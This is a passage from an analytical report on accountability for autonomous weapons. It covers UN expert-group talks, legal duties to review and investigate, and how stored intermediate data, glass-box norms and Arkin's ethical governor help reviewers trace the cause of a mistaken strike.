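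The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the final version "removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability". Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The December draft already lacked these words, so it is unclear when they were removed. They may have returned in a later version, such as the July draft that the Red Cross commented on in a working paper (ICRC, 2026), or Human Rights Watch may have been comparing the report with older texts.

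Human Rights Watch also reports that the final version no longer refers to design and development. This could matter as much as the loss of "traceability", because designers decide whether a weapon can store its intermediate data. An investigator cannot recover a classifier's scores if the software was not built to store them.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later. According to an automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he described measures on responsibility and accountability, and a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". The delegates disagreed about how much this changes. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Russia wanted each state to choose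 its own forms of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey recorded its view that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard.

The review conference in November did not settle the matter. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Wording on traceability could therefore return, but decisions under the convention require consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block it.

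### Does existing law already rule out opaque weapons?

Even without a specific rule, the general law of armed conflict might require weapons that people can explain, as *Algorithmic Fog of War* (Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, 2021) argues.

1. Armed forces want AI for complex tasks in changing and unstructured surroundings. This pushes them toward opaque models, which sacrifice transparency for performance.
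2. Opacity makes it harder to foresee what a model will do and harder to explain afterward why it did it.
3. The law of armed conflict does not regulate opaque AI directly.
4. It does impose duties that depend on foresight or explanation. They arise when a state develops a weapon, when commanders decide to use it, and after the attack.
5. Opacity frustrates these duties to such an extent that the use of fully opaque AI could violate the law.

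The first four steps are fairly secure. The step from "frustrates" to "violates" is harder to justify, because a duty can become more difficult to perform without anyone breaching it. Fog also makes it harder to verify a target, but an attack in fog is not unlawful for that reason alone. Whether opacity leads to a violation depends on what each duty requires.

The argument is strongest for the decision to attack. Commanders who have no sound basis for predicting what the weapon will strike cannot judge whether the attack would be proportionate, and they would break the law by going ahead. The December draft from the GGE on LAWS would similarly prohibit using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

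If the evidence in a weapons review is too poor for a state's lawyers to reach a conclusion, the state has not made the determination that Article 36 requires, even if it approves the weapon.

In both cases, however, the law requires foreseeability. Thorough testing may provide it without any explanation of how the model works. Doctors prescribe some medicines because clinical trials support their use, even though nobody fully understands how the medicines work, and a commander could rely on a classifier for similar reasons.

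Suppose testers run n independent trials in realistic conditions and the classifier never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher. If its true error rate were p, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n at 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without an error, the testers could put the error rate below roughly one in a thousand without knowing which features of the image the classifier uses.

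Both policy texts rely heavily on testing. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries" to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated. Under the UN draft, states make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in two ways, through testing and evaluation and through guidance, training and instructions.

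The reply to Kwik and van Engers is good, but its calculation holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Trials in clear weather reveal little about how the classifier performs in fog. Also, 3,000 frames from ten flights are not 3,000 independent trials. An enemy who learns what fools the classifier can make errors far more common than they would be by chance. A software update can also invalidate the result, so the directive requires new testing after changes. A commander who relies on tests needs to know which version was tested, in what conditions, and whether the weapon is now operating in similar ones. A reviewer later needs the same facts to judge whether that reliance was reasonable.

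Tests are much less useful after an attack. An error rate of one in a thousand does not establish whether a particular strike was an error, or whether the cause was a decoy, a lowered threshold or a track attached to the wrong vehicle. Explanation matters most at this stage, but a violation is also hardest to prove. A state that investigates seriously but cannot find the cause has not necessarily broken the law, just as if the evidence had burned in a crash.

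A state arguably defeats the purpose of its duty to investigate if it knowingly fields a weapon that nobody could investigate. This is a reasonable reading of the duty, but no treaty expressly requires that a weapon be possible to investigate.

Kwik and van Engers also limit their conclusion to fully opaque AI, and say only that its use "could" violate the law. A governed weapon with an opaque classifier still has a governor, rule results and settings that people can read. An end-to-end model is much closer to fully opaque. Kwik and van Engers urge states to build in interpretability during development and to weigh transparency against performance. That advice is sound even if the strict legal conclusion is wrong, because an investigator may still need an explanation.

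### Weapons reviews and the need for records

Lawyers reviewing a weapon need records from before its first engagement that show what it is for, where the military intends to use it and how it performed in tests. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I leaves the review method to each state and does not require states to publish their reviews. After a strike, an investigator can use the review file to check whether the weapon was used as the lawyers assumed. If they approved it for open desert and a commander used it near a town, the investigator can find the discrepancy, provided that the file states the assumption and the weapon recorded its position.

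The 2023 directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development, a completed one before fielding, and a review of intended modifications. Under the 2012 version, the Deputy Secretary could waive other approval requirements in an emergency but not the legal review. The new waiver clause does not make this exception for the legal review. A separate paragraph still requires the military services to conduct legal reviews, so the duty seems to remain, although the wording is less clear than before.

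If a manufacturer retrains the classifier every month, someone has to decide which changes are large enough to need new legal advice. The directive requires senior officials to give a new approval when algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Nobody can apply that test without a record of what the officials approved and what has changed since.

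### The duty to investigate

States must also investigate suspected war crimes. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require them to search for people alleged to have committed grave breaches, such as wilful killing of protected persons, and to bring them before a court or hand them over to another state for trial. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches by their forces, suppress them and report them to the competent authorities. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross found a broader rule that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their nationals or armed forces, or on their territory. The UN draft would add an explicit duty to investigate incidents involving autonomous weapons.

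These rules make considerable practical demands, although none lists the data a weapon must keep. An investigation usually begins when someone has credible information that a violation may have occurred. In an ordinary attack, that person may be a soldier who saw it. With an autonomous weapon, no soldier may be nearby, and the officer who activated it may believe it destroyed a launcher. The weapon's record could then give the attacker's side its first sign of a problem, but only if someone examines it routinely, without waiting for a complaint.

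The duty also affects how long militaries should keep records. Allegations can surface years after a strike, when witnesses can travel or a new government opens its files. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, there is no time limit for prosecuting war crimes. The United States is not a party, but any state faces the same practical problem. A military that deletes its engagement data after 90 days may comply with every published rule on autonomous weapons and still have no data to give an investigator more than a year after the strike.

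## Why does intermediate data help a reviewer find what went wrong?

A mistaken strike can have any of several causes, which look identical from outside. Intermediate data, such as scores and rule results, can help a reviewer tell them apart. The argument for storing this data has four premises.

1. One outcome can have several causes.
2. The causes call for different remedies and point to different people.
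3. The weapon's final action does not separate the causes.
4. Data from the boundaries between components can.

All four are broadly right, but each needs some qualification.

### An invented strike on an ambulance

In a hypothetical case, a governed weapon strikes an ambulance that its classifier labelled as a military vehicle. The military had approved a confidence threshold of 0.85. The strike could have happened in any of four ways.

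- In version one, the classifier's score was 0.78. Someone had loaded a threshold of 0.70, so the label passed. The approved setting would have prevented the strike.
- In version two, the loaded threshold was again 0.70, but the score was 0.93. The label would have passed at either setting, so the wrong threshold made no difference.
- In version three, the score was 0.93 and the loaded threshold was the approved 0.85. The ambulance stood beside an aid post, a protected site where the governor should have stopped any strike, but the aid post was missing from the weapon's map.
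- In version four, the score and threshold were the same as in version three, and the aid post was on the map. The governor put the strike on hold, and an officer overrode the hold.

### Several causes, one outcome

Most of the evidence on this question comes from driverless cars, which have a chain of components similar to that of autonomous weapons and in some cases run on software that researchers can examine. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways for such a car to hit the vehicle ahead. The perception software may miss the vehicle, the prediction software may not predict that it will brake sharply, the planning software may not respond to the braking, or the control software may apply the brakes too late. Any one of these errors can produce the same collision.

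Different teams usually write these components, so a company that knows which one failed also knows whom to ask to fix it. In the ambulance case, the people involved are further apart. Version one leads to whoever loaded the threshold and whoever should have checked it. Version two leads to the engineers who trained and tested the classifier, version three to the staff who maintain the map, and version four to the officer. Retraining the classifier might be the right remedy in version two, but it wouldn't stop officers from overriding holds.

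Some remedies work whatever the cause. Commanders would probably stop using the weapon after any of the four strikes, at least until they knew more. Uber adopted a remedy of this kind after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber later kept it on, which gives some protection against a fault in any part of its own software. Finding the particular cause matters more for a lasting repair and for deciding who should answer for the death.

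The final action sometimes points to a cause. If a weapon struck outside its permitted area, a reviewer would immediately suspect its position data or its boundary check. But in the ambulance case, the command to fire and the point of impact are the same in all four versions. Wreckage and witnesses could prove that the vehicle was an ambulance, but that wouldn't show which version occurred, because it was an ambulance in all four.

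### What each stored item separates

| Stored item | Version one | Version two | Version three | Version four | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to fire and point of impact | Same | Same | Same | Same | Nothing |
| Label | Military vehicle | Military vehicle | Military vehicle | Military vehicle | Nothing |
| Confidence score | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | One from the rest |
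| Loaded threshold | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | One and two from three and four |
| Result of the protected-site rule | Clear | Clear | Clear | Hold | Four from the rest |
| Override | None | None | None | Officer's name and time | Four from the rest |
| Map, compared with an outside list of sites | Complete | Complete | Aid post missing | Complete | Three from the rest |

A reviewer can't tell all four versions apart from any single item, but can do so from the score, the loaded threshold and the rule result together, which are two numbers and a word. The label is also intermediate data, but it doesn't help tell any of the versions apart, so a designer has to choose which data to store with particular faults in mind.

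The map is useful only alongside evidence from outside the weapon. Suppose a fifth version had a score of 0.93, a threshold of 0.85 and no aid post near the ambulance. The weapon's own data would look the same as in version three, because the protected-site rule would return "clear" in both. A reviewer needs a separate list of aid posts to find out whether the rule failed to protect one. The reviewer also needs the approved threshold, which may exist only in the mission orders.

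In the Tempe crash, intermediate data helped investigators find a fault in how the car's software predicted a pedestrian's path. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then labelled her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* explains that whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. As a result, it often treated her as stationary while she was walking across the road.

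These records rule out a missed detection. Wan and colleagues point out that the records also rule out a control error, since the car followed its planned path. But a wrong predicted path does not by itself show whether the prediction software was faulty or had received bad labels. Investigators also had to know the design, in particular that a new label erased the tracking history. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a log of only error messages would have helped little.

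### Replay as a way to find faults

Replay means running the same software version on recorded inputs, either to reproduce a decision or to test a changed one. In a simplified form of the ambulance case, the strike goes ahead if

s ≥ θ and (h = 0 or o = 1)

Here s is the confidence score and θ is the loaded threshold. h is 1 if the governor puts the strike on hold, and o is 1 if an officer overrides the hold. A real governor has more rules and internal steps.

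To test whether the wrong threshold mattered, an investigator replays the decision with θ set to the approved 0.85 and every other recorded value unchanged. In version one, 0.78 is below 0.85, so the label fails and the strike does not go ahead. In version two, 0.93 still passes and the weapon fires again. The wrong threshold therefore changed the outcome only in version one, though an investigator who stopped after finding it would have blamed it in both.

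In a replay of version three, adding the aid post to the map changes h from 0 to 1, so the governor holds the strike. The replay cannot show whether an officer would then have overridden the hold, because nobody faced that decision on the day. In version four, changing o to 0 prevents the strike. Correcting the label prevents the strike in all four versions.

Even in version one, where the result is clear, replay shows only that the approved setting would have prevented this strike, not that the ambulance would have been safe for the rest of the flight. If the label had failed at 0.85, the aircraft would have flown on and taken more pictures of the ambulance, and one of them might have scored 0.87. The recording can't include those pictures because the weapon fired before they could be taken.

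*Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) describes the same difficulty in an earlier method by Gössler and colleagues. Their method replaces a faulty component's logged outputs with those required by its contract, which states how the component should behave. But it treats each component as a black box, so it cannot reconstruct exchanges between components that differ from those in the log. Other researchers found an example in which it misses some causes.

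Driverless-car researchers can avoid part of this problem by rerunning the scene in a simulator. The simulator holds the true position of every object, so Wan and colleagues' tool can replace a component's output with the correct one.

1. The tool first gives the planning software ideal inputs and perfect control of the car. If the car still crashes, planning is at fault. The tool tests planning in this way because no perfect planning software exists to put in its place.
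2. If the crash disappears, the tool goes back to the original software and corrects one other component at a time, until a correction prevents the crash.
3. It then searches that component's messages by repeated halving, to find the last moment at which correct output would still have prevented the crash.

The tool found the right component for every real bug in the researchers' benchmark. Across their tests, it narrowed more than 98% of cases to the right message within 20 minutes. Two runs of the same scene never match exactly, so the tool compares moments when the car had a similar position, speed and acceleration.

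A simulator has no record of what was actually present at a real strike, so investigators would have to reconstruct the scene from wreckage, witnesses and other images. Any mistake in the reconstruction could change the result. Some Dutch military staff are nevertheless optimistic. Schipper (2025) interviewed eleven people with operational, legal and technical roles for the master's thesis *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, and one said that investigators could replay a mission "exactly within the boundaries of the simulation". This was largely an expectation, since the Dutch army did not yet have autonomous weapons in full operation.

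After the Tempe crash, Uber reran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake more than 4 seconds before impact. The result is encouraging about the new software as a whole, but that version included several changes, so the rerun did not establish which of them would have saved her. The replay of version one is more informative about the cause because it changes only the threshold.

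### A cause depends on a standard

The classifier also made a mistake in version one, labelling an ambulance as a military vehicle. Either a correct label or the approved threshold would have prevented the strike, so a reviewer cannot single out one error as "the cause" from replay alone. The tool built by Wan and colleagues stops at the first component whose correction prevents the crash. In version one, a similar procedure would identify either the classifier or the threshold as the cause, depending on which it tested first.

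To find what went wrong, a reviewer needs a standard of correct operation. In *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2019), that standard is a specification for each component. The analyst also has a trace of the failed run, but no access to the code. They first identify the components that broke their own specifications, then work out which of these are liable for the failure of the whole system.

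The answer in version one depends on what the classifier's specification requires. If the classifier must never label an ambulance as a military vehicle, both the classifier and the person who loaded the threshold failed. A more realistic specification might be that labels with a score of 0.78 are right 78% of the time. That allows 22 out of 100 such labels to be wrong, so a single wrong label is consistent with it. The military set a threshold because it expected mistakes at lower scores. Under this specification, the only failure was loading 0.70 as the threshold.

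*Causality and Decision-making* (2025) uses a different kind of standard, comparing the failed configuration of a system with one that the analyst considers normal. In its example, users of an online service see an error, and the analyst traces it to a database fault by comparing the failed state with one in which every component is idle or working.

In version two, the causes of the strike depend on which configuration is treated as normal. If a threshold of 0.85 is normal, the threshold was not a cause. But a critic might argue that the military should have required 0.95 for vehicles on a road that ambulances use. The score of 0.93 would then have failed, so on that view the people who approved 0.85 helped cause the strike, even though the data are the same.

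An engineer can reasonably want to fix both the classifier and the loading procedure, while a command investigator may care mainly about the breach of an order. Either can avoid ambiguity about what "caused" means by writing "the strike would not have gone ahead at the approved threshold" instead of "the threshold caused the strike".

### From a wrong output to its source

Errors spread from one component to the next, so a wrong output doesn't prove that the component that produced it was faulty. In version two, the governor wrongly permits a strike on an ambulance, but its decision is correct for the label it received, "military vehicle".

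*MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driverless cars, accounts for such inherited errors. It adjusts another vehicle's true path for any error the perception software has already made, then measures the prediction software's output against the adjusted path. If perception places a vehicle one metre too far to the left, for instance, a predicted path that is also one metre too far to the left need not count against the prediction software.

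Boundary data can lead a reviewer to the right component fairly often, even with only one failed run. In *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which language models examine the outputs of all the components, lined up by time. It identified the right component for eight of nine real bugs from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. In wider tests, most of its errors came from mistaking one component for its neighbour.

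When the researchers removed the step that reconstructs the surrounding scene (the road, the other vehicles and their movements), the tool had only numerical data to work from and identified the right component in only three of the nine cases. A reviewer of a weapon would probably also struggle with a list of scores and tracks without a map or images.

Nine bugs is a small sample, and every failure in the benchmark appeared within five seconds of the faulty behaviour. The threshold in version one, however, might have been wrong since the previous day, and the map in version three could have been out of date for months. A reviewer needs the history of the settings as well as the flight data to find such faults.

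A reviewer who has identified the right component must also find the defect inside it. In one of the Apollo bugs, a car failed to overtake an almost stationary vehicle because the prediction software expected that vehicle to move into the car's path. The boundary data show the wrong prediction but not its cause, which was a filter that discarded valid predictions in a component with more than 29,000 lines of code. Similarly, in version two of the ambulance case, a reviewer cannot tell from the score of 0.93 why the classifier was wrong.

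### Modular systems and end-to-end models

Everything so far assumes that the weapon has boundaries between components. In a modular driving system, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the data that cross these boundaries include boxes drawn around detected objects and their predicted paths. The boundaries make debugging simpler and let engineers replace one component without rebuilding the rest. End-to-end models lack them, and *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that without intermediate outputs it is hard to tell where an error began or why the car made a particular decision.

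*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes end-to-end models as typically simpler, with fewer components, which gives engineers a reason to build them. But the review *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (January 2026) found that most deployed systems were modular, partly because the loss of interpretability in end-to-end models makes debugging, verification and safety guarantees harder.

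If a weapon combined an end-to-end model with a separate governor, the map, the rule results and any override would still be available, so a reviewer could recognise versions three and four. But there would be no label, score or threshold, so versions one and two could not arise in the same form, and a wrong choice of target would be harder to trace. The governor also could not check whether a target belongs to a permitted category if the model passed on only a position and a proposal to fire. A governed weapon therefore needs some intermediate data for the governor to work, even if no one reviews that data later.

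*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* describes hybrid designs in which engineers train an end-to-end model to produce intermediate results as well as its final output. A weapon with this design could output "military vehicle, 0.93" alongside its proposed action, although the model might not have used that label to choose the action.

*CorrectAD* (2025) uses a second model to explain a driving model's failures. The second model receives video from six cameras and the path that the driving model planned. It classifies the cause of a collision as foreground, background or weather, with a confidence score. This may help engineers choose new training data. For a reviewer it is weaker evidence than a stored score, because the second model infers the cause from the scene and has no record of the driving model's intermediate computations. Its three categories also leave out settings, maps and people,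 which are the causes in three of the four ambulance versions.

### The glass-box approach

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rival approach that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs against explicit norms, without using its internal data. The paper argues that full transparency is not always possible, because a model may be hard to explain, a company may want to protect its trade secrets, or the data may be private. These checks also work for very different kinds of system, so reviewers can compare a neural network with a set of hand-written rules.

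The approach has two stages. In the interpretation stage, people turn a value into norms, and the norms into testable requirements. For example, they might decide that a bank's mortgage software respects privacy if it receives only the information that customers already give the tax agency. In the observation stage, reviewers check whether the system meets these requirements. Requirements that are too loose may guarantee little, while those that are too tight can prevent the system from adapting, as when a bank ties its highest interest rate to a multiple of the central bank's rate, which then falls to zero.

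*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) applies the idea to an unarmed military surveillance drone. The paper treats the drone as a black box, partly because manufacturers often keep their software secret and partly because the people overseeing the drone may lack technical training. Its norms apply to the operators as well as the drone. Before the flight, planners check the map, weather, area of operations and restricted zones, and obtain approval. Afterward, an evaluator compares the flight path with the same limits and notes any violations in a debrief report.

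This procedure belongs to a broader oversight framework that Verdiesen developed with other colleagues. The framework covers the technology, the people who work with it, and the institutions that supervise them, and it divides each of these layers into phases before, during and after deployment. Applying it to autonomous weapons reveals two gaps during deployment: operators no longer control individual actions, and no independent body monitors them. Verdiesen and colleagues suggest that a glass box could fill these gaps. Their drone example, which they call a toy example, does not yet do so because it assumes that nobody has contact with the drone in flight.

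Drawn around the whole weapon in the ambulance case, a glass box might contain these norms:

- The weapon must not strike a medical vehicle. All four versions violate this norm, so it separates none of them.
- The loaded threshold must match the approved one. Versions one and two violate this.
- The map must include every known protected site. Version three violates this.
- An officer may override a hold only under stated conditions. Version four violates this if the conditions were not met and the hold and override are visible outside the weapon.

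With the glass box, a reviewer can therefore identify version three and version four, but cannot tell version one from version two, because they differ only in the classifier's score, which never leaves the weapon.

However, the norms on the threshold and the map apply before take-off, so a planner who enforced them could have prevented the strikes in versions one and three. The score exists only once the weapon is in use. The glass box therefore has an advantage for errors in settings and maps, because it can prevent harm as well as explain it.

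An investigator could tell versions one and two apart without seeing the score if the weapon stored all its sensor inputs. The manufacturer could supply a sealed copy of the software, and the investigator could run it on those inputs with the threshold set to 0.85. The copy would propose the strike in version two but not in version one. But the weapon would have to store far more data for this rerun than a two-digit score.

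The two approaches are similar, because the score is internal to the weapon but is also an output of the classifier. Reviewers could draw a smaller glass box around each component and check its inputs and outputs without opening the neural network inside. Whether they can depends mainly on how the manufacturer built the weapon and how much it is willing to disclose.

Schipper doubts that checks on inputs and outputs are enough for target identification. They suit rules that an outsider can see the weapon obey, such as staying out of a no-strike area, waiting for human confirmation or aborting when uncertain. Correct identification also depends on whether the classifier is reliable in the conditions of the mission, which only thorough testing can establish. Schipper also doubts confidence scores, because no accepted measure relates a score of 0.95 to the quality of a soldier's identification.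 This limits intermediate data too, since a reviewer who finds 0.78 in the record knows that it was below 0.85 but needs test results to know how often such a label is wrong.

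## How does a governor expose the reasons for a decision to fire?

A governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, so it can attach a reason to each verdict immediately. The best-known design is the ethical governor that Arkin, Ulam and Duncan described in 2009. They named it after James Watt's device for keeping steam engines within safe limits, and intended it as a bottleneck that would "force a second opinion" before any use of lethal force. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the US Army Research Office funded the wider project with a three-year, $300,000 grant.

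### From a confidence score to an assertion

For each object that matters to the mission, the perception component sends the governor a pair (p, λ), where p is the perceptual class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ is the confidence score for that classification. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each relevant class. A target counts as "discriminated" when λ reaches τ. When λ is below τ, the weapon may not engage, but it can try to get a better look.

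The governor's legal rules work on assertions, short statements such as "target is discriminated" or "target is near a medical facility", rather than directly on numbers and images. An evidence generator produces these assertions from the perception data, the proposed action, the mission's geographical limits and any external intelligence. It posts them on a blackboard, a shared store that the rule-checking software reads.

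### The constraint record and the order of checks

Each rule, which the designers call a constraint, is a record with fixed fields. This one forbids attacks near cultural sites:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the alternative is an obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | A summary of the law protecting buildings used for religion, art, science and similar purposes |
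| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark |

Another field sorts constraints into classes so that the software can apply them in order. The origin and descriptions let an operator see why the governor permitted or suppressed an attack, but they do not affect the verdict. Rules from the law of war stay in a long-term store, which nobody can change without special two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for each mission go into a short-term store.

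When the decision component proposes an attack, the governor checks it in this order:

1. Is the target discriminated?
2. Does any active prohibition apply? One is enough to block the attack.
3. Does at least one active obligation apply, such as a rule that the weapon must engage enemy convoys?
4. Is the expected civilian harm acceptable, given the military importance of the target?

In symbols, the governor permits the attack only if

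D and not (F₁ or F₂ or ... or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or ... or Oₙ) and H

where D stands for "discriminated", each F is a prohibition, each O is an obligation and H means that the expected harm is acceptable. An attack that breaks no rule still does not go ahead unless some rule calls for it.

If a constraint check fails, the governor sends a suppression message to the gate that controls the weapon. It also reports the unsatisfied constraints to the planning software.

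### The cemetery scenario

The designers demonstrated the governor on a simulated aircraft that searches for enemy forces. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy fighters at a funeral. In the companion paper *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan trace the scenario to a September 2006 news report about US forces that declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

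The cemetery lies inside the area where the aircraft may attack. The decision component proposes an attack because the researchers had set it to attack every discriminated enemy target, so that the governor would have something to stop. The evidence generator then posts several assertions, including that the target is inside the permitted area, is discriminated, is a muster (a gathering of soldiers) and is near a cultural landmark.

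The rule-checking software retrieves the active constraints and compares them with the assertions. Both conditions of the cultural-site rule are true, so the prohibition applies and the governor suppresses the attack before it checks any obligations. The aircraft resumes its mission, and the planning software receives the name of the constraint that caused the suppression.

### What a reviewer could learn from the governor

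One strength of this approach is that a lawyer who knows nothing about machine learning could read the failed constraint, compare it with its legal source and see which assertions triggered it. The lawyer might also notice that the description protects the cultural site, while the logical form protects any target near one. Someone also had to decide that a cemetery is a landmark and what distance counts as near. This translation is more cautious than its source, but another could be less cautious, and the weapon follows the logical form rather than the description.

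The record has no field for who wrote the rule, who turned it into logic, a version or a date, so an investigator could not tell from it whether someone had changed the rule a week before a strike. The designers also use the activity field both to leave out rules that a mission does not need and to mark an operator's override, so "inactive" could mean either.

The governor also gives fuller reasons for refusing an attack than for permitting one. When it refuses, it names the constraints that were not satisfied. When it permits an attack, there is no failed constraint to name. Each pass through the algorithm ends with the instruction "report status", but the designers do not define what the report contains. Most investigations will concern attacks that went ahead, and a useful record of these would list the obligation that required the attack and every prohibition that the software checked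 and found not to apply.

Even the data behind a refusal may be lost, because the evidence generator recomputes the blackboard in every cycle in which the governor receives a proposed action. The old assertions disappear unless another part of the system has copied them. The governor exposes data to its own rule-checking software, but this does not store it for a reviewer. Storage would take little space. If the governor ran ten times a second with 50 one-bit assertions, an hour of assertions would take up 10 × 3,600 × 50 = 1.8 million bits, or 225 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs.

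Even a complete archive of assertions would not record the margin by which each one was true. The first two versions of the ambulance strike, with scores of 0.78 and 0.93, would leave identical assertions. Similarly, "near a cultural landmark" does not record the distance. The designers also planned to let outside intelligence revise λ, by a method they had not yet chosen. If a camera gave 0.78 and an intelligence report raised it to 0.88, the assertion would record neither the original score nor the report. If the report was wrong, a reviewer could spend weeks looking for a fault in the classifier.

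Correct rules also give wrong results when an assertion is false or missing, as in the ambulance case, where the aid post was not on the map. Rule-based software commonly treats a missing assertion as false. If a governor did this, missing data could block an attack by removing the obligation to carry it out, but it could also keep a prohibition from applying, and the prohibitions are the rules that protect civilians.

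A correct result can also hide a false assertion. Suppose everyone at the funeral was a civilian and the classifier had labelled them as fighters. The governor would still have stopped the attack and given the cultural-site rule as the reason. A reviewer who read only that reason would conclude that the system had worked, and the classifier would make the same mistake with the next crowd, perhaps in an open field where the cultural-site rule would not apply.

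### The assumption about target discrimination

All this depends on software being able to discriminate targets accurately, and measure its own uncertainty, despite the fog of war. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan call this a "major assumption".

Critics objected that cameras, radar and heat sensors do not give a robot the information it needs to distinguish combatants from civilians, especially in a war against insurgents, or to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. One of their examples was the Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft site from one on the roof of a school.

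Arkin replies by comparing robots with soldiers. In reasons reproduced by the blog Lemonodor (2008), he argues that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, and that a robot need not do this. A robot could also combine information from more sources faster than a person can, and in a mixed team it could monitor everyone's conduct and report breaches. On this view, a weapon only has to be better than soldiers usually are. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects in *Robots and respect* that the reply relies on a controversial and essentially consequentialist moral framework, one that judges conduct by its results.

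Image classifiers have improved a great deal since 2009, which weakens the objection about sensors. The objection about a person's status has weakened less, because a picture may not show whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding livestock. Even if a classifier makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do, a reviewer still has to find out whether a particular strike was a mistake.

The 2009 paper could not settle the dispute. Its evidence comes from simulator demonstrations, two of them described in detail, without a physical robot. They show that the rules can run and can stop an attack, but they do not measure how often perception fails. In the second scenario, the governor permits an attack on a convoy even though the people in a nearby taxi might die. It bases this decision on a table that sets an acceptable level of civilian harm for each of five levels of military importance.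 The designers describe the table's values as purely hypothetical. To review such a decision after a real strike, an investigator would need the table, the estimate of harm and the name of whoever rated the target's importance.

### The responsibility advisor

The companion paper describes a second component, the responsibility advisor, which links the governor's rules to named people. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training, and the software checks them over a network. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has already approved. The screen presents the obligations one at a time, in plain language and with related past cases, and the operator has to accept every one. The screen then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types a name to accept responsibility,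 and the advisor passes the constraints to the governor.

A record of these steps would show who accepted which rules. It would be much weaker evidence that the operator understood them, because people can accept rules without reading them. Arkin and colleagues had implemented only part of the advisor, and in their feasibility experiment a researcher played an inexperienced user. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in two scenarios, including the cemetery. The experiment did not measure whether real operators would follow the law more closely with the advisor.

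The paper also assigns responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into machine-readable form. The constraint record would need extra fields for their names.

During the mission, an operator can override the governor in either direction. The paper combines the governor's setting with the operator's switch using the "exclusive or" function, in which the switch reverses whatever the governor decided:

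| Governor's setting | Override switch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| May fire | Off | Can fire |
| May fire | On | Cannot fire |

One person can stop the weapon immediately, without giving a reason. Overriding a refusal to fire takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must first read and check off an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate. The system then logs the override and notifies US military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override entirely, so that the weapon can err only by not firing.

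"Can fire" appears in two rows of the table, so a log that contains only the result does not show whether an attack was ordinary or forced through by two officers. The log should also include both inputs, the governor's setting and the switch position. Suppose an operator uses the switch to stop an attack that the governor had permitted. If the switch stays on and the governor later changes its own setting to "do not fire", the result becomes "can fire". A sensible implementation would avoid this by treating "stop" and "permit" as separate commands, which would also make the log easier to read.

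Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot's beliefs can be well known and perhaps even inspected, assuming that the robot uses explicit representations and does not learn. In a weapon with a learned classifier, their argument therefore covers the assertions and constraints but not the process that produced λ.

*ARC* (2026), a scheme for robots in general, makes the authorisation more specific with a record that ties one robot, one class of task and one site to a named person and the evidence behind the approval. An investigator could use this record to show that an approval did not cover the place where a strike happened, which a typed name alone would not show.

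### Runtime assurance

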